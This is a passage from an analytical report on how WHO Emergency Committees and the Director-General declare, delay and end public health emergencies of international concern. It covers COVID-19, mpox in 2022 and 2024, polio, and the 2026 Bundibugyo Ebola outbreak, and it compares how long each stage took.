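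On 29 January, the day before the declaration, British Airways, Lufthansa and United announced that they were suspending flights to mainland China. By then, delaying the declaration could no longer prevent disruption to travel.

### A late alarm or an ignored one?

The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. It blamed both the committee and the Regulations, saying the Regulations' rules on confidentiality, verification and thresholds were too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus.

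The panel was at least as critical of governments, and called February 2020 "a lost month". Only a minority of countries introduced comprehensive measures after the declaration, and many waited until March, when the virus was spreading widely at home or their hospitals were filling up. On 4 February Tedros told member states that China had 20,471 confirmed cases and that 24 other countries had 176 between them. Those countries still had a chance to trace most of the known chains of infection.

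Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after declaring a PHEIC, the WHO's highest formal alert. Most governments did not act forcefully during those 41 days, a much longer delay than the eight days in January. Clark herself said that with an earlier declaration "we might still have ended up in the same place", according to *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*.

Countries responded differently to the same warning, which also suggests that its date was not decisive. The panel examined 28 countries and found that those which recognised the threat early and acted comprehensively did much better. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam aimed to contain the virus aggressively. Many Asian governments had rebuilt their emergency systems after SARS. A few countries acted before they had confirmed a single case. Such governments needed little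 prompting from the WHO, and the others would probably have waited even if the declaration had come on 22 January.

The panel said governments failed to act because they did not fully appreciate the danger or know how to respond, and because they thought waiting would do them less harm than closing schools or restricting movement over a threat that might turn out to be mild. An earlier declaration, on 22 January, would have done little about the second reason, because even less was known about the virus then.

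Still, the content of the WHO's warning may have made it easier to ignore. On 23 January Tedros had called the outbreak "an emergency in China" but not yet a global one. When he declared a PHEIC a week later, he praised China's response at length and stressed how few cases there were elsewhere. The first of his seven recommendations was to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. But the committee also told every country to prepare for active surveillance, isolation of patients and contact tracing, and said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they took strong measures.

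The recommendation on travel also damaged the WHO's authority. Villarreal points out that the WHO cited no epidemiological evidence for the recommendation and began to change its wording within days. Many governments ignored it, including some that controlled the virus best. Their success made the WHO's advice look less reliable just when the organisation was asking governments to follow its other recommendations. That success doesn't prove that travel bans worked, because these governments also used other measures.

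Governments' inaction in February therefore explains more of the lost time than the eight-day delay. A more serious criticism of the WHO is that 22 days passed between the first reports and the first committee meeting. If it had told governments early on to assume transmission between people, they would have known what to prepare for, though it is uncertain how many would have listened.

The word "pandemic" seemed to have more effect than the PHEIC declaration, although the Regulations did not then define it and it triggered no legal powers. Many governments acted soon after Tedros used the word on 11 March. But by then 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases, so governments may have been responding to their own outbreaks. The 2024 amendments have since given the word a legal meaning by defining a "pandemic emergency".

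### The binary choice and the proposal for an intermediate alert

On 23 January the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, which would better reflect the severity of an outbreak and the measures it required. Six days later Tedros compared the existing system to a traffic light with only green and red. He wanted a yellow light to warn that an event was "quite serious, but not totally red".

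Committee members who thought the outbreak was dangerous but the data were poor could vote only for the highest alert or for none. The proposed middle level might have let the divided committee agree on a warning on 22 January. Governments would then have learned that the experts were seriously worried, and the WHO could have raised the alert as the evidence improved.

But if the outbreak already met the legal definition, as the Independent Panel and Eccleston-Turner believe, a yellow alert would have given members a comfortable way to avoid saying so. They might have kept it in place on 30 January as well. A committee that values agreement is likely to settle on the middle option whenever its members are divided.

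Governments also seem unlikely to have acted on a yellow alert, since so many did little after a red one. A lower level might even have weakened the warning by leading governments to think that anything below red could wait. It would not necessarily have protected travel and trade either, since airlines were cancelling flights when there was no formal alert.

The legal difficulty was how to create the new level. On 30 January the committee asked the WHO to explore a version that would not require states to renegotiate the Regulations. Such an alert would have been quick to introduce, but the Director-General could not have issued temporary recommendations under it. Fidler's 2015 objection would therefore have applied, since the Director-General could already draw attention to an outbreak without declaring a PHEIC.

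Creating an intermediate alert level with legal consequences required an amendment to the International Health Regulations. The United States was among the countries that proposed intermediate alerts, according to Nannini and Burci, but negotiators eventually rejected the idea. A future committee with uncertain evidence will face the same choice that divided the members in January 2020, which was whether or not to declare an emergency.

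### Ending the COVID-19 emergency

Tedros also needed the COVID-19 committee's advice before he could end the emergency. The committee met fifteen times. In January 2023 it still advised him to continue the emergency, although it thought the pandemic was probably at a transition point. It also asked the WHO to find other ways to keep governments' attention on the disease after the emergency ended.

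There was a reasonable case for waiting. The virus was still evolving, and many people lacked access to vaccines and treatment. If governments thought the end of the emergency meant the danger was over, they might close testing programmes and dismiss staff they would need if a worse variant appeared. Some medical products also depended on the WHO's emergency-use listing, a procedure for assessing them before full approval.

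The committee considered these issues again on 4 May 2023. Deaths, hospital admissions and intensive care cases had fallen, and most people had some immunity from infection or vaccination. WHO's *Statement on the fifteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) records that 82% of adults over 60 worldwide had completed a first course of vaccine. WHO officials told members that the emergency-use listings would continue, so ending the emergency should not cut off supplies.

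The WHO still rated the global risk as high. But the committee went through the three parts of the PHEIC definition and observed that COVID-19, though widespread, was no longer "an unusual or unexpected event". An outbreak must meet all three parts, so failing one was enough to justify ending the emergency, even if the virus still posed a risk to other states. The members advised Tedros to move to long-term management, and he ended the emergency the next day.

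The argument for continuing the emergency to hold attention had weakened by then. Tedros told the same meeting that countries were reporting much less surveillance data and that the public was increasingly tired of the pandemic. Both had happened while the emergency was in force, so the declaration was not holding attention very well. Continuing it for that purpose might also have made the next declaration less convincing, by giving governments reason to think that the WHO kept emergencies going after the exceptional danger had passed.

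### Polio and standing recommendations

The polio emergency began in 2014 and was still in force in 2025, as the committee continued to find a risk. By its 37th meeting, in December 2023, the polio committee was openly discussing whether to replace the emergency with another arrangement.

The reasoning that ended the COVID-19 emergency makes it difficult to describe polio as unexpected after more than a decade. The best reason for treating polio differently is that countries are working together to eradicate it, and a few infections carried across a border can undo years of work. Nobody expected to eliminate COVID-19. The eradication effort explains why polio needs international coordination, but that coordination doesn't have to come from a procedure designed for extraordinary events.

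Standing recommendations, which Tedros issued for COVID-19 and mpox in August 2023, allow coordination to continue without a declared emergency. They differ from temporary recommendations mainly in how they begin and end.

| | Temporary recommendations | Standing recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| When the Director-General can issue them | After determining that there is a PHEIC | For a specific, continuing health risk, with or without a PHEIC |
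| Who must advise | Emergency Committee | Review Committee |
| Duration | Three months, renewable | No limit in the Regulations |
| Are they binding? | No | No |

The Director-General or a state may propose standing recommendations, and the Director-General must submit them to the World Health Assembly for consideration. Nannini and Burci think the drafters probably wanted governments to have some political oversight of advice that could affect travel and trade for years.

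The change from temporary to standing recommendations was gradual. When Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency, he issued a final set of temporary recommendations to cover the three months while a Review Committee considered the longer-term advice. He then issued standing recommendations for governments to maintain their COVID-19 plans and keep reporting deaths, illness and genetic sequences. He set them to expire in April 2025, although the treaty did not require an end date.

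The WHO can use standing recommendations to keep asking for surveillance and vaccination after an emergency ends, which weakens the argument for prolonging the emergency to hold attention. But standing recommendations have no regular deadline like the Emergency Committee's three-month review, so an end date like the one Tedros set for them is useful.

The polio committee suggested in December 2023 that the WHO explore the same approach. Events with mpox later gave some reason for caution. Tedros had originally set the mpox recommendations to expire on 20 August 2024, but he declared a new mpox emergency on 14 August.

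## What happens when the Director-General acts without the committee's agreement?

Tedros has twice declared an emergency without the committee's agreement. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox, although nine of the fifteen participating members opposed it. In May 2026 he declared one over Ebola before a committee had met, and its members endorsed the decision two days later. Laboratories had confirmed only ten Ebola cases when he declared the emergency, but by December the outbreak was the second-largest on record for the disease.

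### Mpox in June 2022

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox that causes fever and a painful rash. It had infected people in parts of West and Central Africa for decades. In May 2022 doctors began to find mpox, which the WHO then called monkeypox, in many countries that had never reported it, mostly among men who have sex with men.

The committee first met on 23 June, when WHO knew of 3,040 cases in 47 countries. According to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022), a few members held differing views, but the committee "resolved by consensus" to advise against a declaration. Tedros accepted the advice, and later said that eleven members had opposed a declaration and three had supported one.

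The members agreed unanimously that the outbreak had an "emergency nature" and needed an intense response. They asked the WHO to look at it again after a few weeks and listed developments that should prompt a reassessment, including faster growth over the next 21 days, significant spread to more countries, more severe illness, and infections passing from people back into animals. The list did not specify which developments would justify a declaration.

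### Nine against, six in favour

Tedros reconvened the committee on 21 July. By then, countries had reported 14,533 cases, nearly five times as many as in June. The members reviewed nine considerations based on their earlier list and found a significant change in two. More countries were reporting their first cases, and case numbers were rising in parts of West and Central Africa. WHO staff still rated the risk as moderate globally and high in Europe.

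The members had not reached a consensus after seven hours. The meeting report, which WHO (2022) published with the declaration, sets out the arguments on each side.

| Issue | In favour of a declaration | Against a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Cases were rising in a growing number of countries, and the true number was probably higher | Twelve countries had most of the cases, none showed exponential growth, and some showed early signs of decline |
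| People at risk | Children and pregnant women had caught the virus, and immunity had fallen since the end of smallpox | Nearly all cases were in one group, which targeted measures could reach |
| Severity | The disease caused significant illness, with unfamiliar symptoms | Severity seemed low |
| Stigma | The WHO should address stigma, and it was no reason to hold back | A declaration could harm men who have sex with men, especially where homosexuality is a crime |
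| Effect of declaring | More political commitment, money and coordination, including on access to vaccines | The WHO's existing alerts and guidance were working, and public alarm would create unnecessary demand for vaccine |

Both sides said they were protecting the same people, and evidence about the virus could not settle their disagreement over how to do so. Supporters cited leaders of gay and transgender communities in several countries, who wanted the WHO to use every tool it had. Opponents reported that communities in some countries feared a declaration would make it harder to limit stigma.

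The members' expertise may have mattered as much as their numbers. People familiar with the meeting told the journal *Science* that support came mainly from specialists in mpox and in gay and transgender health, and opposition from generalists in global health. *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022), the article as reprinted by the European HIV patients' group EATG, also reports tense emails and text messages between participants afterwards. If the account is right, which outsiders cannot check, Tedros sided with the members who knew most about the disease.

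### Tedros's reasons

Tedros declared the emergency on 23 July. At the press conference (transcript in WHO, 2022), he went through the five matters that Article 12 requires a Director-General to consider. First, countries' reports showed that the virus had spread rapidly to places where it had not appeared before. Second, the outbreak met the three criteria in the definition of a PHEIC. (The second item in Article 12 is the decision instrument in Annex 2, which contains similar questions.) Third, the committee had not reached a consensus. Fourth, the scientific evidence was insufficient and left "many unknowns". Fifth, there was a clear risk of further international spread, although the risk to international traffic was low.

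WHO staff rated the global risk from mpox as only moderate, and most of the committee opposed declaring an emergency. Tedros gave more weight to how fast the outbreak was spreading, and to its new modes of transmission, about which, he said, "we understand too little". He treated that uncertainty as a reason to act, although in January 2020 he had treated gaps in the evidence on COVID-19 as a reason to wait.

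### Did he overrule the committee?

Tedros said he had acted "as a tie-breaker", though he acknowledged in the same answer that a simple majority of members opposed a declaration. The WHO's Mike Ryan argued that Tedros was not going against the committee's advice, because without a consensus it had given none. *Science* had written in a headline that Tedros "rejected" the advice, but changed the headline after the WHO made the same point.

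Ryan's argument is technically sound but hard to reconcile with what the WHO had done before. When the COVID-19 committee split evenly on 22 January 2020, it reported this as advice against a declaration, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. In July 2022 he declared one with less support from committee members. He did not explain why an even split had led him to wait in 2020, and criticism of that delay may have influenced his 2022 decision.

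Many outside experts welcomed the decision. Boghuma Titanji, a virologist at Emory University, told *Science* that it was the right step and had been a month earlier. Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown law professor, called it "bold", according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Declares Global Public Health Emergency Over Monkeypox Virus Outbreak* (2022). On this view, the procedure had worked as the drafters intended, because the experts gave their advice and an official with the legal power to decide took responsibility for the decision.

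Other experts worried about the process or the possible consequences. Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics, who has studied the history of PHEICs, called the decision unprecedented. She thought the committee's failure to agree showed how inconsistent the process was, because the outbreak clearly met the legal criteria. Governments, she said, "need to trust that the process is the same each time". Stephen Morse, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, warned that declaring emergencies too often could make people take them less seriously.

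The declaration could also have weakened the committee. If a Director-General can set aside a majority and call the result a tie, members may take less care over their advice and governments may pay less attention to it. Zhang and Guo (2025) argue in *To tier or not to tier* that when the science is uncertain, people accept emergency decisions largely because of trust built beforehand. A committee whose advice seemed optional might add little to that trust.

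That worry is less serious because Tedros disclosed the disagreement. On the day of the declaration, he said how many members were on each side and published both sides' arguments, so readers could judge whether he had good reasons for disagreeing with the majority. This was more informative than the consensus statements of earlier committees, which had included little about dissent. But he should have said plainly that he was departing from the majority view, because calling himself a tie-breaker made the committee look more evenly split than it was.

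The declaration did less for access to vaccines than its supporters had hoped. On 23 July the WHO believed that about half of the countries reporting cases had secured the main vaccine, but did not know whether the rest had. Zhang and Guo note that the declaration did not bring equitable access. The WHO could ask countries with large stockpiles to share doses but could not force them to.

### Agreement on mpox in 2024

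The committee and Tedros agreed when mpox became an international emergency again two years later. A new strain, clade Ib, had emerged in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2023 and spread to neighbouring countries. *Note from the editors* (2024), in the journal *Eurosurveillance*, reports that the members reviewed the data on 14 August 2024 and advised that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and that Tedros declared one the same day. *Public health round-up* (2024), in the WHO's own *Bulletin*, also records that he acted on the committee's advice. The events of 2022 had not prevented them from working together, and because the committee agreed with him, consulting it caused almost no delay.

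A day earlier, on 13 August, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, had declared mpox a "public health emergency of continental security" on the advice of its own experts. Such a declaration is separate from a PHEIC and has no effect under the International Health Regulations. *From PHEIC to PHECs* presents the power to make one as a way for Africa to regain influence over global health security. It adds that the WHO committees' membership, deliberations and use of the criteria have often attracted scrutiny.

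Tedros was probably not just following Africa CDC, because the WHO must have called the committee together before 13 August. But a second organisation that has its own experts and can declare emergencies itself makes it harder for the WHO not to declare one over an African outbreak. The WHO could have acted sooner. *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia*, an editorial in a regional edition of *The Lancet*, points out that Uganda, Rwanda, Kenya and Burundi had reported their first mpox cases in July without prompting a declaration.

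A second alarm can also cause confusion if the two organisations disagree. Zhang and Guo object on similar grounds to proposals for regional alerts within the WHO. They think such alerts could fragment the response and weaken states' obligations to help countries outside their own region. In 2024 the two organisations agreed, declaring emergencies a day apart, so governments did not have to choose between them. Tedros ended the second mpox emergency in September 2025.

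### Declaring the Ebola emergency before a meeting

Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease, had no approved vaccine or treatment in May 2026. By 16 May, Ituri, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, another 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, within 24 hours. Both patients had travelled from the Congo and had no apparent link to each other.

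On 17 May, after consulting both countries' health ministers, Tedros declared an emergency. His statement, published by WHO, addressed each part of the PHEIC definition. He called the event extraordinary because the outbreak was probably much larger than the number of confirmed cases. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, there were unexplained clusters of deaths across Ituri, and at least four health workers had died. The Kampala cases showed that the virus had already crossed a border, and the affected countries needed international help to find out how far it had spread.

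Tedros acted on far fewer cases than in earlier Ebola emergencies. Margaret Chan had declared the West African emergency of 2014 after almost 1,800 confirmed and suspected cases, and Tedros had waited until there were more than 2,000 in the Congo in 2019. In 2026 there were about 250, most of them unconfirmed.

Acting so quickly meant relying on uncertain information. The first version of the statement reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. A second test was negative, and the WHO corrected the statement the same day. The mistake did not undermine the declaration, because the Kampala cases were enough to show international spread. But a declaration that relied on a single reported case abroad could lose much of its justification within hours if that case turned out to be a false positive.

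By declaring first, Tedros avoided the risk that the committee would refuse. It had already refused three times, in 2018 and 2019, to back an Ebola declaration for the same part of the Congo. Declaring first saved little time, because the committee met on 19 May and he could have had its advice within two days. In 2024 he had received advice and declared on the same day.

However, declaring an emergency before the committee meets makes it more awkward for members to object, because they would have to contradict a public decision. If they do, governments hear within days that the world has an emergency and that the WHO's own advisers doubt it. Some members may keep their doubts to themselves to avoid this. In May 2026 the evidence was strong enough that the committee would probably have agreed even if it had met first. In a closer case, it would be harder to tell whether members endorsed the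 declaration because they agreed with it.

### What the committee still contributed

The members agreed with Tedros that the event was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. On 17 May he had published only informal "WHO advice", which he said he would refine after hearing from them. The formal recommendations WHO published on 22 May are longer and differ from that advice in several ways.

| Subject | Advice of 17 May | Recommendations of 22 May |
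|---|---|---|
| Travel and trade | No country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade | Suspending flights or refusing entry is not recommended at this time |
| Screening of departing travellers | International airports, seaports and major land crossings | All airports, ports and ground crossings |
| Armed conflict | No specific measure | Negotiate safe corridors for health workers and patients |
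| People under movement restrictions | No specific support | Food, water, money and psychological support |
| Reports to the WHO | Newly affected countries report confirmed cases immediately | Affected countries report cases daily, and every country reports quarterly on what it has done |

The recommendations also include practical details missing from the first advice. There is a warning that GeneXpert, an automated testing system, can't detect Bundibugyo virus. There is also advice for affected countries to keep providing malaria treatment and maternity care during the outbreak, and to follow up survivors.

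The WHO did not say which changes came from the committee's members. Its staff had five more days to work on the text, so some of the improvements may have been their own. The committee did stress that the response had to account for one of the most difficult settings possible, which is consistent with the additions on security and support for people under restrictions.

The change in the wording on travel is harder to explain. On 17 May the WHO wrote that border closures "have no basis in science". Five days later it dropped that claim and limited its recommendation to the time of publication. The later version is easier to defend, because it does not commit the WHO to the view that travel restrictions could never help. It may also have sounded less firm to governments considering a ban.

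The committee continued to advise Tedros after May. At its second meeting, in August, it praised Uganda for controlling the virus quickly but called the growth of the epidemic in the Congo a matter of "grave concern", according to WHO. After the third meeting, on 17 November, Tedros followed its advice that the emergency should continue. WHO said new recommendations issued on 25 November called for better security and faster research.

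### Was the Ebola declaration lawful?

The declaration was lawful from the start under the permissive reading of Article 12, because both affected states agreed. Under the stricter reading, the decision of 17 May could only be preliminary.

The WHO's conduct mostly fits the permissive reading, since Tedros called his decision a determination and held back only the temporary recommendations. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* also gives that reading some support. It summarised Article 12 as a sequence in which the Director-General assesses the event, consults the affected states and only then seeks the committee's views. But the paper also lists whether an event is a PHEIC among the subjects on which the committee advises, so it does not settle the question.

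What Tedros said in 2022 seems to conflict with the permissive reading. He said he was "required to consider five elements", and he listed the committee's advice among them. In 2026 he made a declaration without that advice. The statement and the declaration are compatible if the duty applies only when there is advice to consider, as there was in July 2022. He did not say this in 2022, but the question had not yet arisen.

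The dispute had little practical importance in 2026, because the committee gave its agreement on 19 May, as the stricter reading requires. Its supporters could treat the emergency as properly declared from then on, and the temporary recommendations came later. A harder case would arise if a committee met after a declaration and disagreed with it. Under the permissive reading, the emergency would continue until the Director-General ended it, while under the stricter reading he would have to decide again with the committee's advice, though he could still reach the same conclusion.

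The mpox declaration of 2022 therefore set a different precedent, that a Director-General can decide against most of the committee's members. Tedros had consulted the committee twice and knew its members' reasons when he decided, so his action was lawful on either reading. The Ebola declaration established that a Director-General can decide before hearing from the committee, provided that the affected governments agree.

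The new route requires the agreement of the governments concerned. The governments of the Congo and Uganda cooperated, and Tedros thanked them for their "frankness in assessing the risk". But a government that wanted to hide or play down an outbreak could refuse to agree, and the Director-General would then have to go through the committee. The quickest procedure may therefore be unavailable when a government is most likely to cause delay.

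### Travel bans against advice

The United States introduced its entry ban within days of the declaration. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan for 90 days and linked the measure to the football World Cup, which it was about to co-host. The US government also arranged to open a quarantine centre for Americans on a Kenyan military base without involving Kenya's health authorities. The Kenyan High Court suspended the plan.

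Völkerrechtsblog argues that blanket bans fit poorly with Article 43 of the Regulations, which requires extra measures to have a scientific basis and to restrict travel no more than necessary. It cites studies of earlier outbreaks that found travel restrictions delay the spread of disease but don't prevent it. When there is no vaccine, even a short delay could justify a brief ban while hospitals prepare, but this is a weaker argument for the American ban, which officials were still renewing in November.

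The bans are some evidence for the old fear that a declaration provokes restrictions. But the CDC had issued its travel notices before Tedros acted, so the declaration may have affected when the bans were imposed more than whether they were. Declaring later would not necessarily have prevented them, since the late declaration in 2014 did not prevent restrictions.

The bans could still make the next early declaration harder to obtain. The Congolese and Ugandan governments agreed that there was an emergency, and their people then lost access to two wealthy countries. To avoid similar bans, another government in their position may refuse to agree, or may report cases more slowly.

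### A shortage of money

Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026) reports that a joint Africa CDC and WHO plan estimates the cost of the next phase of the response, from November 2026 to May 2027, at about $1.58 billion. This figure doesn't measure any shortfall in funding, but evidence of one goes back to the first weeks. Völkerrechtsblog reported in July that teams in the field were persistently unable to meet demand. The European Union had given €15 million in humanitarian funding and flown in 100 tonnes of supplies. Germany had pledged about €160 million to the Congo and Uganda over two years, but for development aid in general.

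American money for the outbreak arrived quickly, but larger cuts had come first. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the United States had cancelled about 80% of its foreign aid agency's global health awards, and that thousands of community health workers who watched for unusual illness were dismissed as a result. The WHO had also lost its largest contributor and had reduced some programmes in the Congo and Uganda. An emergency appeal can pay for treatment centres and protective equipment, but it can't quickly rebuild a network of local health workers, who might have noticed the deaths in Ituri earlier.

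### The epidemic after an early declaration

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases in the Congo by 2 December, including 6,209 deaths. An earlier WHO bulletin (2026) reported 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Laboratories therefore confirmed about 62 new cases a day between those dates, compared with about 87 a day in the four weeks covered by the CDC's August order. The epidemic no longer seems to be accelerating, though violence and missed cases make the daily figures unreliable.

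Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026) reports Africa CDC's finding that, 28 weeks in, the 2026 outbreak had caused 1.5 times as many cases and deaths as the West African epidemic had at the same stage. The WHO had taken almost 20 weeks from the first official notice to declare an emergency in West Africa. If the date of the declaration were the main influence on an epidemic, the 2026 outbreak should have been smaller.

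The Congolese outbreak that began in 2018 is a closer comparison. It affected Ituri and North Kivu, which still account for most new cases in 2026, and armed groups were active there then too. Tedros did not declare that emergency for almost a year, but after more than eight months there were only 1,206 cases. Health workers had an experimental vaccine for that outbreak, but in May 2026 they had none for Bundibugyo virus. The later outbreak had also probably spread for some time before anyone identified it. Either difference could easily outweigh the benefit of an earlier declaration.

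A declaration can do little about the remaining problems in the Congo. The WHO calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Health workers have been following up 79% to 84% of patients' known contacts each week, below the 95% target, and Africa CDC reports that they are missing other contacts altogether. In the three weeks before 17 November, 452 of the 720 recorded deaths happened outside treatment centres. Those patients probably received little care and could have infected the relatives who looked after them.

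Even so, the epidemic might have been worse without the declaration, and the record outside the Congo is much better. When the committee met in August, Uganda had reported no new cases since 16 July. The virus later reached Kenya and Nigeria, but by early December both were close to declaring their outbreaks over, and the Congo was the only country with active transmission. Under the May recommendations, the Congo's neighbours were to prepare laboratories, train health workers and set up teams to trace contacts, the measures that stop an imported case from starting an epidemic.

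It is hard to say how much the declaration contributed to this success. Uganda had found its first cases before Tedros acted and had good reason to respond without him. In 2014, Nigeria contained an Ebola outbreak that began when a sick traveller arrived more than two weeks before the WHO declared that emergency. Health ministries' records would be stronger evidence if they showed that officials released money or staff because of the declaration.

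An early declaration also can't recover time lost before the WHO knows about an outbreak. Tedros acted as soon as laboratories had confirmed a handful of cases, but there were already 80 suspected deaths.

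## Do committees apply the legal test, and where does delay arise?

Emergency Committees have often not explained why an outbreak did or did not meet the legal definition of a PHEIC, and they have sometimes drawn opposite conclusions from similar facts. Their explanations have become fuller since 2020. But in most emergencies the committee caused little of the delay. Seven of the nine declarations came before the committee's first meeting or within eight days of it, and the wait for the Director-General to convene the committee was usually longer.

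### The reasons committees gave

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, examined the statements from 66 committee meetings on nine outbreaks between 2009 and early 2020. They checked each statement for the three parts of the PHEIC definition and for other reasons, such as an approaching mass gathering or gaps in knowledge about the virus. Committees often did not say which criteria an outbreak had met, and they interpreted the criteria differently from one outbreak to the next. Since 22 of the 66 statements concern polio, comparisons between outbreaks are more informative than totals.

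*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 101 statements on ten outbreaks, from April 2009 to November 2023. One researcher read every statement and marked recurring themes, without starting from fixed categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main ones. Like Mullen and colleagues, they found that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently. This is only partly independent confirmation, because Mullen and colleagues had already read most of the statements.

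According to the 2020 study, the H1N1 and Zika committees treated ignorance about the virus as part of what made those events extraordinary. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) also came from a new and poorly understood virus, but its committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without calling the outbreak extraordinary.

The polio and MERS committees also treated the hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, differently. The polio committee cited the approaching hajj as a reason to continue its emergency, because the disease might spread abroad. The MERS committee did not count the pilgrimage towards that risk, although the virus was circulating in the Arabian peninsula.

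In the third pair, from 2016, the Zika committee supported a declaration in February without mentioning a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response. The yellow fever committee acknowledged that the disease threatened other states and that the response needed more international support, but advised against a declaration. Judging by the committees' statements, yellow fever met more of the definition than Zika did.

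Some other contrasts are less convincing. Hemmat and colleagues point out that the MERS committee cited the lack of established transmission between people as a reason not to declare an emergency, while the COVID-19 committee knew of such transmission on 23 January 2020 and still advised against declaring one. These positions are compatible if transmission between people is necessary for an emergency but not sufficient.

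Different outcomes can also have a good medical explanation. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares the Ebola outbreak of May 2026 with the cluster of Andes virus, a hantavirus, on a cruise ship that month. The early death rates were similar, at 33% and 27%, and both events affected several countries, but Tedros declared an emergency only over Ebola. Hantaviruses rarely pass between people and have never caused a large, sustained epidemic that way. Craig and colleagues think the memory of the West African Ebola epidemic also gave the WHO a reason to act early on Ebola.

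### How far the statements can be trusted

The published statements do not record the committees' full discussions. WHO (2023) describes a document site for committee members and technical staff, but the statements don't show what was shared there. Both studies also left out press conferences, where chairs have sometimes revealed more than the written text. For example, only a recording shows that the Ebola committee was nearly unanimous in April 2019. A committee may have discussed all three criteria carefully and then published a paragraph that mentioned only one. The studies therefore show that committees often failed to justify their advice in terms of the definition, not that they ignored it.

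Deciding what a short statement implies also takes judgement. Mullen and colleagues recorded that the H1N1 committee had found all three criteria met, including that the event was extraordinary. Hemmat and colleagues found no explicit mention of "extraordinary" in the same decision. The first H1N1 statement is only 217 words, so readers have to infer much of the reasoning. Lawrence Gostin, a co-author of the 2020 study, had publicly urged the WHO in 2019 to reconsider its refusal to declare an emergency over Ebola. That gives him a stake in the argument, but the statements are public, so anyone can check the coding against them.

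The written reasons have since improved. Hemmat and colleagues found that statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 words afterwards, and that the mpox statements of 2022 were the first to discuss all three criteria substantially. But the committee that advised ending the mpox emergency in May 2023 relied on falling case numbers and did not go through the criteria again. In 2026 WHO gave reasons for the Ebola declaration under each of the three criteria, but these were the Director-General's, published before the committee met.

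Committees have also based their advice partly on whether a declaration would attract attention. This may be sensible policy, but it is not part of the definition. In July 2019 members of the Ebola committee thought the world needed to "take notice", and in January 2023 the COVID-19 committee wanted to "maintain global attention". If attention counts, it becomes easier to declare an emergency over a neglected outbreak than over an equally dangerous one that governments are already watching.

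### How long each stage took

Dates indicate who was responsible for a late declaration more reliably than statements do. The table gives separate figures for the wait before the first committee meeting and the time from that meeting to the declaration.

| Event | WHO first learned of it | First meeting | Declaration | Days before meeting | Days from meeting to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
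| H1N1 influenza | 11 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 14 | 0 |
| Polio | No single date | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | Unknown | 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 136 | 2 |
| Zika | By early December 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | About 60 or more | 0 |
| Ebola, Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 77 | 273 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 22 | 8 |
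| Mpox | May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 23 to 53 | 30 |
| Mpox, second emergency | No single date | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | Unknown | 0 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 14 | Declared 2 days before |

Several starting dates are approximate. For H1N1, the table uses the day Mexican officials began discussing unusual respiratory infections with the WHO's regional office, as *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes. Mexico formally notified the WHO a few days later. For Zika, the table uses the date of the alert that the WHO and its regional office issued about neurological disorders, two months before the committee met. The polio and second mpox emergencies involved diseases that the WHO had followed for years. A bulletin from WHO's Africa office dates the 2026 declaration to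 16 May, a day earlier than the published statement does.

Most declarations have come soon after the committee's first meeting. The intervals in the last column total 320 days, of which the 2018 Congolese Ebola outbreak accounts for 273 and the first mpox emergency for 30. The remaining 17 days are spread over polio, West African Ebola and COVID-19.

The committee and Tedros share responsibility for the 273 days. The committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, which gave Tedros a reason to wait, but he decided when to reconvene it and did not do so for 177 days.

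The Director-General and WHO staff are mainly responsible for delay before the first meeting, because nobody else can convene a committee. Some of that delay is unavoidable, since laboratories have to identify the disease and governments may be slow to share what they know. In 2026, identifying the disease took ten of the twelve days between the WHO's first alert and the declaration. The alert came on 5 May, laboratories confirmed Bundibugyo virus on 15 May, and Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May.

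That explanation does not account for the delay in West Africa. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2014) had already reported Ebola on 23 March, with 49 cases and 29 deaths. Hardiman records that the first committee met within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, so assembling a committee was not the obstacle. Most of the 136 days passed because senior officials chose not to ask for advice.

Committees can also be slow to meet about outbreaks that are never declared emergencies. According to Mullen and colleagues, the WHO learned of MERS on 22 September 2012 and convened a committee 290 days later. The yellow fever committee met four months after Angola's notification. Neither wait delayed a declaration, but both left governments without the committee's advice for months.

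### What other research found about delay

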